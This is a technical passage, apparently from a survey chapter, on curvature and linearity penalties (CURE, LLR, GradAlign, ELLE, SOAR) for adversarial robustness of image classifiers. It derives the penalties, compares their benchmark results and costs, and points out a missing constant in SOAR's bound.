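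CURE's starting point is a penalty on all the eigenvalues μᵢ of H. The sum of their squares is the squared Frobenius norm, and random vectors can estimate it, as they can for the Jacobian:

$$\sum_i\mu_i^2=\|H\|_F^2=\mathbb{E}_z\|Hz\|_2^2,$$

where the entries of z are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Computing Hz doesn't require H itself. The finite difference introduced earlier approximates it from two gradients:

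$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h}.$$

Random directions are a wasteful choice when only a few eigenvalues are large. Suppose that one eigenvalue dominates. For a random z of length 1, ‖Hz‖² is on average 1/3,072 of that eigenvalue squared. For a z with a cosine of 0.43 to the top eigenvector, it is 18%. Each product takes another pass through the network, so the team uses a single direction per image and bases it on the gradient. Since they want robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, they take the signs of the gradient and scale them to length 1:

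$$z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)}{\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2},\qquad \text{objective}=\ell(x)+\gamma\,\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|_2^2.$$

The strength γ absorbs the factor 1/h². Using the gradient itself instead of its signs gave almost identical results. Although the penalty only targets curvature along one direction, the estimated Frobenius norm of the whole Hessian also fell during training.

The step h grew from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then stayed there. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a step of 1.5 changes each of them by 6.9/255, so x + hz is nearly the FGSM point for a budget of 8/255. (The team gives the range as 0 to 255, but on that scale the step would change each value by less than a thirtieth of a level, which would defeat its purpose.)

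Single-step adversarial training computes the loss at almost the same perturbed point as CURE. The curvature that CURE penalises leads to catastrophic overfitting in single-step training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested whether adding CURE's penalty to FGSM training, with the full FGSM step in place of hz, could prevent this overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached 80.20% clean and 47.25% robust accuracy.

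The long step also lets CURE detect kinks in ReLU networks. In the one-pixel model from earlier, the slope of the loss is 0 at x = 0 and 50 at x = 0.02, so a step of 0.02 to the right gives a squared difference of 2,500. CURE could not choose this step itself, because the gradient at x = 0 is exactly zero and has no sign. The penalty depends only on the gradients at the two end points, so it misses kinks beyond x + hz and changes of slope that reverse before that point.

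### Results on CIFAR-10

Moosavi-Dezfooli's team fine-tuned two ordinary networks with CURE for 20 epochs, and attacked them with PGD-20 at 8/255.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
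| WideResNet, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE is 7.4 points less robust than adversarial training on the smaller network and 4.4 points less robust on the larger one, where its clean accuracy is also 4.2 points lower, so the abstract's description of it as "on par with adversarial training" is generous. The team suggests that adversarial training captures higher-order effects that CURE misses, or that they had not found the best γ and h. On SVHN, with a budget of 12/255 and ten PGD steps, CURE reached 28.4%, while another group had reported 33% for adversarial training.

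Small derivatives at the data can be a sign of gradient masking, so the team tested the WideResNet with stronger attacks. PGD with 40 or 100 steps lowered its accuracy only to 41.1%. SPSA, which estimates the gradient from loss values at random nearby points instead of backpropagating, lowered it to 44.5%. If the gradients had been badly misleading, SPSA should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did, because it doesn't use them.

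AutoAttack later confirmed this. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein measured robust accuracies of 38.50% for the WideResNet and 33.70% for the ResNet-18, 2.9 and 2.6 points below the original figures. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost 3.0 points, falling to 44.04%, while several other defences lost more than 20. Most of the WideResNet's drop came from changing the attack's objective. Its accuracy under the APGD attack was 41.72% with the cross-entropy loss and 38.50% with the ratio of logit differences. CURE therefore does improve robustness, but its WideResNet is 5.5 points behind Madry's network.

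### What CURE costs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two backward passes for CURE, against about ten for a strong attack, and note that CURE needs only 20 epochs of fine-tuning. Their count of passes leaves out double backpropagation. Each of the two input gradients takes a forward and a backward pass, and differentiating that gradient with respect to the weights takes two more. An update therefore takes at least eight passes, as many as PGD training with three steps. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022), Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues timed both methods at about 500 seconds per epoch on the same type of GPU. Ordinary training took 100 seconds, and training with a plain gradient penalty took 270.

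CURE still needs much less computation than PGD-10, which takes 22 passes per update. Its short fine-tuning phase is less of an advantage, because it starts from a trained network and because fine-tuning on DeepFool examples also took only 20 epochs.

### Does low curvature cause robustness?

Adversarial training lowers curvature, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that this lower curvature makes networks robust, rather than being a side effect of whatever does. They support this with CURE, which penalises curvature without ever training on the loss at an adversarial example. The resulting network is robust, and its eigenvalues and loss surfaces are much like those of an adversarially trained network.

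The difficulty is that CURE's penalty can fall either because the gradients at x and x + hz become more alike or because both become smaller. Halving the gradient everywhere cuts the penalty to a quarter without making the loss any straighter. A smaller gradient also improves robustness by itself, since the lower bound above is c/‖g‖ at zero curvature.

Srinivas and colleagues separate the two effects with a normalised curvature, the spectral norm of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient. Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. To lower it, they built networks from layers with limited curvature. They replaced ReLU with the function

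$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{\beta a}}{2},$$

which approaches ReLU when β is large and a straight line when β is close to zero. Training adjusts β in every layer and penalises large values. The networks also limit how much each linear layer can stretch its input, because stretching increases the curvature of the layers that follow. These limits apply at every input, while CURE acts only near the training images.

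They trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and attacked them with PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2.

| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.66 | 270.89 | 77.42% | 16.11% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.04 | 69.50 | 77.16% | 17.66% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.86 | 89.47 | 77.20% | 38.09% |
| Low-curvature network and gradient penalty | 9.87 | 25.30 | 77.29% | 42.70% |
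| CURE | 8.86 | 116.31 | 76.48% | 39.04% |
| Adversarial training | 7.99 | 63.79 | 76.96% | 44.98% |

Lowering normalised curvature to a quarter of its original value, without shrinking the gradient, barely improved robustness. CURE more than halved the gradient's length, but its results were close to those of the plain gradient penalty, which produced equally short gradients in about half the time. Much of CURE's benefit in this experiment therefore probably came from smaller gradients. Curvature still mattered once the gradient was small, since adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points, even though the gradient became slightly longer.

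A stronger attack, APGD with a target class, gave a similar ranking. The low-curvature network kept 23.7% accuracy, CURE 50.1% and the gradient penalty 50.3%. Combining CURE with the gradient penalty gave 60.8%, compared with 55.2% for adversarial training, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. This result is encouraging for penalties that cover both terms of the Taylor expansion, but the adversarial training was weak, with three steps and an ℓ2 budget of only 0.1.

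The table may also understate the importance of curvature. The ordinary network's Hessian had an average spectral norm of 6,062. Over a distance of 0.2, constant curvature of that size would add ½ × 6,062 × 0.2², or about 121, to the loss, far more than cross-entropy normally reaches. The network's activation function is nearly a ReLU, so the Hessian probably reflects sharp bends that cover very small distances. Smoothing them would not necessarily make the loss straighter over the distance an attack covers, which is what CURE measures with its long step.

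Srinivas's team describes low curvature as necessary for robustness, but their theorem is an upper bound on how much the loss can change, so it proves only that low curvature and a small gradient are together sufficient. The claim that low curvature causes robustness also depends on the gradient being small. Low curvature makes the gradient at the clean input a better guide to the loss nearby, but if that gradient is large, the model is still easy to fool.

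*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that a robustness certificate can fail when it leaves out the gradient. An earlier certificate used only the curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights, on the grounds that the gradient vanishes when training has reached a minimum. The average gradient does vanish there, but the gradients of individual examples need not. In Opazo's counterexample, three training examples have the same input, 1, but two have one label and the third has the other. Their gradients cancel at the minimum, but moving the input of one of the two examples that share a label to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the certificate allows.

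Srinivas and colleagues also report that the gradient and Hessian norms of their networks were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, although normalised curvature hardly differed. A penalty applied at the training images can therefore look much more effective during training than it is on new images.

### Other ways to lower input curvature

CURE estimates curvature only near each training image, so it can't guarantee anything about the rest of the perturbation budget. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) bounds the curvature for all inputs. In a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, the Hessian of the difference between two logits depends on the input only through the activation's second derivatives. These derivatives have a known range, so the Hessian's eigenvalues can be bounded for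 every input. The method uses these bounds to compute an ℓ2 distance within which no attack can succeed, and training can penalise the bounds directly.

On MNIST, this certified 69.79% of test images for a two-layer network, 57.78% for three layers and 53.19% for four. Another method, based on interval bounds, certified about 45% in each case. These are small networks, however, and the curvature bounds become less useful when they are much larger than the true curvature.

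You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, use a curvature limit that holds in any network. With respect to the logits, the Hessian of cross-entropy never has an eigenvalue above ½. If an attack δ changes the logits by Δ, then

$$\ell(x+\delta)\ \le\ \ell(x)+\Delta\cdot(\pi-y)+\tfrac14\|\Delta\|_2^2,$$

where π holds the class probabilities at the clean input. You and Lee train on the right-hand side, with δ from a single-step attack. This made existing single-step methods more robust, probably, they conclude, because the loss surface around the inputs became smoother. The inequality is exact for the δ that the attack finds, but a stronger attack may find a worse one.

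It may also be possible to lower input curvature without a penalty. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) connects input curvature to the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. The connection is easiest to see in the first layer. If the layer computes Wx, and s is the gradient of the network's output with respect to Wx, then the gradient with respect to the weights has length ‖s‖‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to the input has length at most ‖W‖‖s‖. Unless W is large or x is small, a network with small weight gradients must also have small input gradients.

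Stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate η is stable only at minima where a measure of weight curvature is at most 2/η. Larger learning rates should therefore lower the curvature in the weights and, by the inequality above, in the inputs. The argument assumes that training is close to convergence and that the factor relating the two curvatures does not fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked the second assumption only on a three-layer network for MNIST. They also approximate the Hessian by its Gauss-Newton part, which for squared error is JᵀJ, so their result limits the slope of the logits as much as the curvature of the loss.

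Their experiments test whether an attacker can change attributions, which are heat maps showing which pixels influenced a prediction. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a larger learning rate cut a ResNet-50's average sensitivity score from 0.61 to 0.10 without extra computation. An explicit gradient penalty reached 0.11, but training took about four times as long. These experiments don't show whether the predicted classes also became harder to change.

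Too little curvature can also reduce robustness, at least in the activation function. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) adversarially trained networks whose activation functions had different peak second derivatives. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10, and lower outside that range. The common Swish function has a peak of 0.5, while ReLU's kink corresponds to an infinite peak. The pattern held for two architectures, two datasets and three kinds of adversarial training, though with only one run per setting. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline above 10 to sharper curvature with respect to the weights, which they measured, and the decline below 4 to networks being too close to linear to fit the data well.

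## Penalising the error of the linear approximation: LLR

CURE compares the gradient at the clean input with the gradient at one other point, chosen in advance. The local linearity regulariser (LLR) of Qin and colleagues searches the whole perturbation budget for the point where the loss differs most from its linear approximation, and penalises the size of that difference. LLR keeps the attack loop of adversarial training but shortens it. Unlike the gradient penalties, it evaluates the loss away from the clean input.

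### The linearity gap and its bound

For a change δ, the gap between the loss and its linear approximation is

$$e(\delta)=\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-g\cdot\delta\big|,$$

where g is the input gradient at x. As before, γ(ε, x), the local linearity measure, is the largest gap within the budget. The bound it puts on the change in loss follows from adding and subtracting g·δ:

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)| = \big|\,g\cdot\delta+[\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-g\cdot\delta]\,\big| \le |g\cdot\delta|+e(\delta)\le |g\cdot\delta|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

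The first inequality is the triangle inequality, and the second holds because no gap exceeds γ. In the two-pixel model with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the largest gap is at the corner that PGD reached. The loss rises by 0.1608 there and the linear approximation gives 0.1345, so γ is 0.0263 and the bound is exact.

Because γ depends on the loss at the far end of the budget, a model can't shrink it just by becoming more confident. For the two-pixel model, γ is 0.46 at a budget of 0.4, which is enough to change the prediction. Multiplying the logits by ten raises γ to 10.0, although the same change almost eliminated the first-order penalty. γ also reflects kinks in the loss. The one-pixel ReLU model from earlier has zero gradient at the clean input, but its γ is 1.10 at a budget of 8/255.

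Qin et al. measured γ on CIFAR-10 while training networks adversarially with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, which led to catastrophic overfitting, γ was around 10, compared with around 0.1 for four or more steps.

### The training algorithm

LLR minimises

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,|g\cdot\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}|,$$

where δ_LLR is the change with the largest gap, and λ and μ set the strengths of the two penalties. Each update works as follows:

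1. Compute the loss and the input gradient g at the clean images.
2. Draw a random δ within the budget for each image.
3. Take k steps that increase e(δ), and project δ back into the budget after each one. Since g stays fixed, a step needs only the gradient at x + δ, as in PGD.
4. Add λe(δ) + μ|g·δ| at the final δ to the clean loss.
5. Backpropagate to the weights. This takes double backpropagation, because g depends on the weights.

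By a simple count, an LLR update with k steps takes 6 + 2k passes, compared with 2 + 2k for PGD training. LLR therefore takes more computation than adversarial training with the same number of steps, and saves time only if it works with fewer steps.

A short search can also miss the gap. In the one-pixel model, about two-thirds of random starting points lie where the loss is flat. The gap and its gradient are both zero there, so the search does not move and the penalty is zero. Even with a perfect search, the objective would not be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the bound requires the largest value of |g·δ| within the budget, which is ε‖g‖₁, while LLR uses the value at δ_LLR.

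### Why a small gap also limits the slope

A loss can be perfectly linear and very steep, so it is not obvious that penalising γ alone should make a model robust. Cross-entropy helps here because it is curved. Take a two-class model in which δ changes the margin by Δ, and let π be the probability of the correct class. If the logits are linear, the slope and curvature terms of the loss are the same as in logistic regression:

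$$|g\cdot\delta|=(1-\pi)|\Delta|,\qquad \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta=\tfrac12\,\pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2.$$

Squaring the slope term gives 2(1 − π)/π times the curvature term. When the quadratic approximation is accurate, the curvature term is the gap e(δ), and so

$$|g\cdot\delta|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma}{\pi}}.$$

Qin and colleagues prove this for any number of classes, with an extra term for the error of a quadratic approximation that uses the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian. Because of the square root, γ has to be below 0.0045 to guarantee a slope term below 0.1 when π is 0.9. The bound is also weak for images that the model gets badly wrong, where π is small and cross-entropy is nearly linear.

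On CIFAR-10, penalising γ alone gave 49.38% robust accuracy, and adding the slope penalty raised this to 51.13%. The slope penalty mattered more on ImageNet, where adding it raised robust accuracy from 41.3% to 47.0%.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main comparison used a 40-layer network at 8/255. All the networks below have softplus activations, log(1 + eᵃ), a smooth version of ReLU. The untargeted attack tries to raise any wrong logit above the correct one, while the multi-targeted attack targets each wrong class in turn.

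| Training | Clean accuracy | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training is slightly ahead of LLR under the untargeted attack and 3 points behind under the stronger multi-targeted attack. Qin's team suspects that some gradient masking happens even in standard adversarial training. The activation function also matters, since adversarial training with ReLU reached only 46.89% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack. LLR's lead over TRADES almost disappears when it is compared with the published TRADES model, which has a different architecture and reached 52.58% under the same attack.

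LLR used 15 inner steps for this result, which comes to 36 passes per update, more than PGD-10 takes. The 52.81% is therefore evidence that the penalty works, but not that it saves computation.

The experiment with two inner steps is more relevant to training compute. With only the γ penalty, LLR reached 44.50% robust accuracy and 90.46% clean accuracy on a 28-layer network, while two-step adversarial training fell to 0.0% robust accuracy. With one step, LLR's robust accuracy was only 1.6%. But two-step LLR takes ten passes per update, the same as four-step adversarial training, which reached 45.91% robust accuracy on a slightly wider network. For the same number of passes, LLR's clean accuracy was about 3 points higher, but its robust accuracy was no better.

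Two-step adversarial training doesn't have to collapse at this budget either. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 48.43% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, which is probably about a point weaker than the multi-targeted attack. The network was smaller and was trained with a step size of half the budget, no random start and a short schedule. Its clean accuracy was 82.15%, well below LLR's, so the two results may partly reflect different trade-offs between accuracy and robustness.

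### Results on ImageNet

The strongest evidence for LLR comes from ImageNet at 4/255, where Qin and colleagues trained a 152-layer network. LLR with two inner steps reached 47.0% robust and 72.7% clean accuracy, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training for 110 epochs on 128 TPU cores took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training.

The test covered only 1,000 images, which gives each robust accuracy a standard error of about 1.6 points, but a difference of 7.3 points is too large to be mainly luck. The attack is a bigger source of uncertainty, because robust accuracy was measured with the untargeted attack alone. Targeting all 1,000 classes would have taken days. The team also ran an attack that targets one random wrong class per image, but it succeeded on only 0.4% of images for LLR and 0.5% for adversarial training, so it hardly separates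 the two. The fivefold speed-up also depends on using 30 steps for the baseline. On CIFAR-10, four steps were nearly as good as sixteen, though the team says that ImageNet often needs many steps to avoid gradient masking.

At a budget of 16/255, LLR lost its advantage. Even with ten steps, its robust accuracy was 6.1%, against 6.3% for a published adversarially trained model, and its clean accuracy was 51.2%, against 64.1%. The team argues that this budget is too large to be a sensible test. In one example, the attack erased the kerb beside a bobsled and drew faint objects on the white background. The training schedule may also explain part of the failure. According to the training details, the budget was to grow to 16/255 over 90 epochs, but training stopped after 55. If both numbers are correct, the network never trained at the full budget.

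### AutoAttack and attempts at replication

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* tested LLR's public CIFAR-10 model with AutoAttack and measured 52.84% accuracy, compared with the 52.81% originally reported. This was the only one of the 49 deterministic models tested whose reported accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. The original attack used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, far more computation than AutoAttack needs. The paper did not test the ImageNet model, so its 47.0% accuracy lacks the same confirmation.

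Replicating the training has been harder. *SOAR* (2020), which introduces a second-order penalty, reports that its team could not reproduce CURE's results with either the public code or their own. Qin's team, however, trained its own version of CURE and got better results than the original. For LLR, *SOAR* cites a failed attempt by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*. These failures suggest that the training recipes are sensitive to details. They don't cast doubt on the robustness of the published CIFAR-10 models, which AutoAttack tested directly.

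### GradAlign: keeping gradients parallel

LLR penalises nonlinearity instead of training on attacked images. Other researchers kept the single-step attack and added such a penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting. FGSM finds the exact worst point if the input gradient is the same throughout the perturbation budget, so *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* tracks the cosine between the gradients at the clean input and at a random point nearby. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch of FGSM training. At the same time, accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD and rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM.

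The same thing happened in a network with a single layer of four convolutional filters, which is small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

The remedy, GradAlign, adds this penalty to FGSM training:

$$\lambda\,\big[1-\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\,\nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big)\big],$$

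where η is a random change within the budget. It requires no search, but it does require double backpropagation, and training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
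| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, PGD-2 does slightly better than GradAlign and takes only about 1.5 times as long as FGSM. GradAlign is worth the extra training time at the larger perturbation budget, where the other fast methods collapse in some or all runs. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training didn't collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, so the penalty brought no benefit.

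Without the FGSM attack, GradAlign barely improved robustness. The cosine ignores the length of the gradients, so a steep, perfectly linear loss gets no penalty. The cosine is also unstable when the gradients are close to zero. In some runs at 26/255, the network gave every image the same label, which made the loss constant, but the penalty rose to its value for unrelated gradients.

### ELLE: a linearity test on three points

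Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, remove double backpropagation. Their method, ELLE, draws two random points x_a and x_b within the budget and a third point between them, x_c = (1 − α)x_a + αx_b, with α random between 0 and 1. If the loss is linear, its value at x_c is the matching average of the values at the ends. ELLE penalises the squared difference:

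$$\big[\ell(x_c)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a)-\alpha\,\ell(x_b)\big]^2.$$

This contains no input gradients, so ordinary backpropagation is enough. For a smooth loss, the expression in brackets is approximately

$$-\tfrac12\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(x_a-x_b)^\top H\,(x_a-x_b),$$

so the penalty measures curvature along the line between the two random points.

On CIFAR-10, a 30-epoch run took 5.06 minutes with FGSM, 6.29 with ELLE and 15.89 with GradAlign. ELLE needs more memory because it passes three extra points through the network for each training image. A variant, ELLE-A, leaves the penalty off until the linearity error is more than two standard deviations above its past average, then applies it at full strength and lets it decay.

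| Training | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Clean, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with GradAlign | 44.66% | 80.50% | 17.46% | 44.35% |
| FGSM with CURE's penalty | 43.60% | 77.74% | 18.25% | 52.49% |
| ELLE | 42.78% | 80.13% | 18.28% | 59.73% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 79.81% | 18.03% | 59.21% |
| PGD-10 | 46.95% | 79.11% | 24.77% | 59.64% |

ELLE-A is about as robust as GradAlign at 8/255 and trains in well under half the time. The comparison at 16/255 is probably unfair to GradAlign, whose clean accuracy varied widely between runs. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 20.56% for GradAlign under AutoAttack at 16/255. All the single-step methods are well behind PGD-10 at that budget. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested a version of LLR, but it measured the gap at one random point instead of searching for the point where the gap is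 largest, so its 42.18% at 8/255 is weak evidence about the original method.

ELLE is most useful when training is long or the perturbation budget is large. The team trained a wide network for 200 epochs with ELLE and with N-FGSM, which prevents collapse at moderate budgets by adding strong noise before the FGSM step. Under PGD-20 at 26/255, ELLE had 14.25% accuracy and N-FGSM had 0.00%. At 8/255, N-FGSM didn't collapse and had higher accuracy than ELLE, 41.86% compared with 39.41%. On ImageNet at 8/255, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM raised robust accuracy from 13.32% to 14.58% but lowered clean accuracy from 43.29% to 38.04%.

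ELLE still collapsed on CIFAR-10 with a penalty weight λ of 100 or 1,000, and the recommended values are between 4,000 and 20,000. Such large weights make sense because ELLE samples random points. Averaged over random pairs, the curvature term is proportional to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so one large eigenvalue among thousands of small ones contributes little in a typical direction.

This may also be why ELLE depends on the FGSM attack. On SVHN, with perturbations of up to 12/255, ELLE reached 32.17% robust accuracy when trained with FGSM and 5.07% without it. LLR's γ penalty worked without training on attacked images, probably because its search finds the directions in which the loss curves most. Random points don't require that search, but they provide much less information about the worst case.

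### Is lost linearity the cause of the collapse?

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also penalises the linear approximation error during single-step training, and combines this with a scaled step size. *SORA* (2026) moves the second-order information into the fast attack itself. SORA is compared against GradAlign with λ fixed at 0.2, the value the GradAlign paper used for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That paper used a λ ten times larger at 16/255, so a comparison at larger budgets would need a different setting.

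These methods assume that catastrophic overfitting happens because the loss stops being locally linear. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) found in experiments with a simple network that high linearity may be sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting, but is not necessary. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to the weights instead. If that is right, the sudden loss of linearity could be a symptom rather than the cause, and a method that controls the weights directly might prevent catastrophic overfitting without evaluating the loss at extra points.

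## Bounding the second-order expansion: SOAR

CURE and LLR both respond to curvature, but neither maximises the second-order expansion over the whole budget, which is NP-hard for an ℓ∞ budget. SOAR, the second-order adversarial regulariser, replaces the maximum with an upper bound that can be estimated from a few gradients. Ma and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Adversarial Robustness through Regularization*, later titled *SOAR*, as an alternative to adversarial training. SOAR appeared to beat adversarial training by 13 points under PGD, but it was 21 points behind under one of the attacks in AutoAttack.

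### From the expansion to a matrix-vector product

The expansion has a linear term, g·δ, and a quadratic one, ½δᵀHδ. The derivation first merges them by adding an extra entry to δ that always equals 1:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}H&g\\g^\top&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \delta'=\begin{pmatrix}\delta\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \ell(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta=\ell(x)+\tfrac12\,\delta'^\top M\delta'-\tfrac12.$$

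For an input with d values, M has d + 1 rows and columns. Multiplying out δ′ᵀMδ′ gives δᵀHδ + 2g·δ + 1, so this step only rewrites the second-order expansion.

Next, the ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d replaces the ℓ∞ box, so the squared length of δ′ is at most dε² + 1. A quadratic form on vectors of limited length is largest along the top eigenvector, which gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta\Big]\ \le\ \frac{d\varepsilon^2+1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}(M)-\frac12.$$

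Finally, the largest eigenvalue is never more than the Frobenius norm of M, which random vectors can estimate. Ma's team puts the average length of Mz in its place, where the entries of z are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The training objective becomes

$$\ell(x)+\frac{d\varepsilon^2+1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_z\|Mz\|_2-\frac12.$$

If a is the part of z that multiplies the pixels and b is its last entry, then

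$$Mz=\begin{pmatrix}Ha+b\,g\\ g\cdot a+b\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only Ha takes much computation, and SOAR approximates it with the difference between two input gradients, as CURE does. SOAR draws the direction at random, whereas CURE chooses it from the gradient.

### How loose the enclosing ball is

For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072. At 8/255, the ball has a radius of 1.74, which is larger than the full range of a colour value (0 to 1). The ball's volume is about 10⁹⁶⁶ times that of the box, but volume is a poor guide to how much the maximum grows, because that growth depends on the directions in which the loss rises.

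For the slope alone, the maximum is ε‖g‖₁ over the box and ε√d‖g‖₂ over the ball. These are equal if all entries of the gradient have the same size. If only one entry is nonzero, the ball overstates the maximum by a factor of 55. For curvature along one eigenvector, the factor is squared, so it ranges from 1 to 3,072. For real gradients, the factors are probably much closer to 1. If the entries are roughly normally distributed, the ball overstates the slope term by 25% and the curvature term by 57%. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms were proportional, which is consistent with a roughly constant factor. Adjusting the strength of the penalty could offset such a factor.

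In the two-pixel model with a budget of 0.1, a different step does most of the damage.

| Estimate of the rise in loss | Value |
|---|---|
| True maximum within the box | 0.161 |
| Expansion, maximum over the box | 0.159 |
| Expansion, maximum over the enclosing ball | 0.163 |
| Bound with the largest eigenvalue of M | 1.041 |
| Bound with the Frobenius norm of M | 1.065 |

The jump from 0.163 to 1.041 comes from the extra entry. This entry should stay at 1, but the eigenvalue bound limits only the total length of δ′, so the entry can shrink and leave more length for the pixels. Even with a budget of zero, when no attack is possible, the bound on the rise in this example is 1.011.

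A different scaling would remove most of this. Let r = ε√d be the radius of the ball, and give the extra entry the value r instead of 1. The same argument then yields

$$r^2\,\lambda_{\max}\begin{pmatrix}H&g/r\\g^\top/r&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which is 0.165 in the example and goes to zero with the budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, r is 1.74, so SOAR's choice of 1 is less far off. A completely flat loss still gets a bound of 1.51 on its rise, but a constant offset has no effect on training.

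The Frobenius norm could also be much larger than the largest eigenvalue, up to 55 times as large if all 3,073 eigenvalues had the same size. In practice, few eigenvalues are large. For a ten-class ReLU network, M has rank at most ten away from the kinks, so the Frobenius norm is at most 3.2 times the largest eigenvalue.

### A missing constant in the last step

The proof sets the Frobenius norm of M equal to the average length of Mz. As with the Hessian in CURE, however, it is the squared norm that equals the average squared length. The average of a length is generally smaller than the square root of the average squared length, so the last step goes in the wrong direction for an upper bound. The discrepancy is largest for a matrix of rank one. If M = μuuᵀ with μ positive and u of length 1, then ‖Mz‖ is μ times the absolute value of a standard normal number, and its average is

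$$\mathbb{E}_z\|Mz\|_2=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\mu\approx0.80\,\mu.$$

Another appendix of the same paper states this mean correctly for a single normal variable.

The inequality as stated fails for a constant loss. With g and H both zero, M has a single 1 in its corner and the average length of Mz is 0.80. For a small enough budget, the formula gives a maximum rise of about −0.10, but the true rise is 0. The inequality can also fail at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. If every entry of g has size 8/255 and H = ggᵀ, the expansion rises by 7.60 at the worst corner of the box, but the formula gives a maximum of 5.96.

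The repair is a factor of √(π/2), or about 1.25. For any M with top eigenvector u, the length of Mz is at least |u·Mz| = λ_max|u·z|, and averaging gives

$$\lambda_{\max}(M)\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;\mathbb{E}_z\|Mz\|_2.$$

With this factor, the bound in the last example is exactly 7.60. The omission matters for the claim that SOAR is an upper bound on the expansion. It matters less for training, where it makes the penalty 20% weaker than intended, and the other steps are usually loose enough to offset it. Even the corrected bound applies only to the Taylor expansion, not to the loss itself.

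### Why the penalty switched itself off at clean inputs

When Ma's team computed the penalty at the clean images, the network's confidence in its predictions rose to nearly 100% during training and the penalty stopped working. The logistic calculation predicted this failure, since both derivatives of the cross-entropy vanish as the model becomes confident. When g and H are close to zero, only the 1 in the corner of M is left, and changing the weights cannot reduce it.

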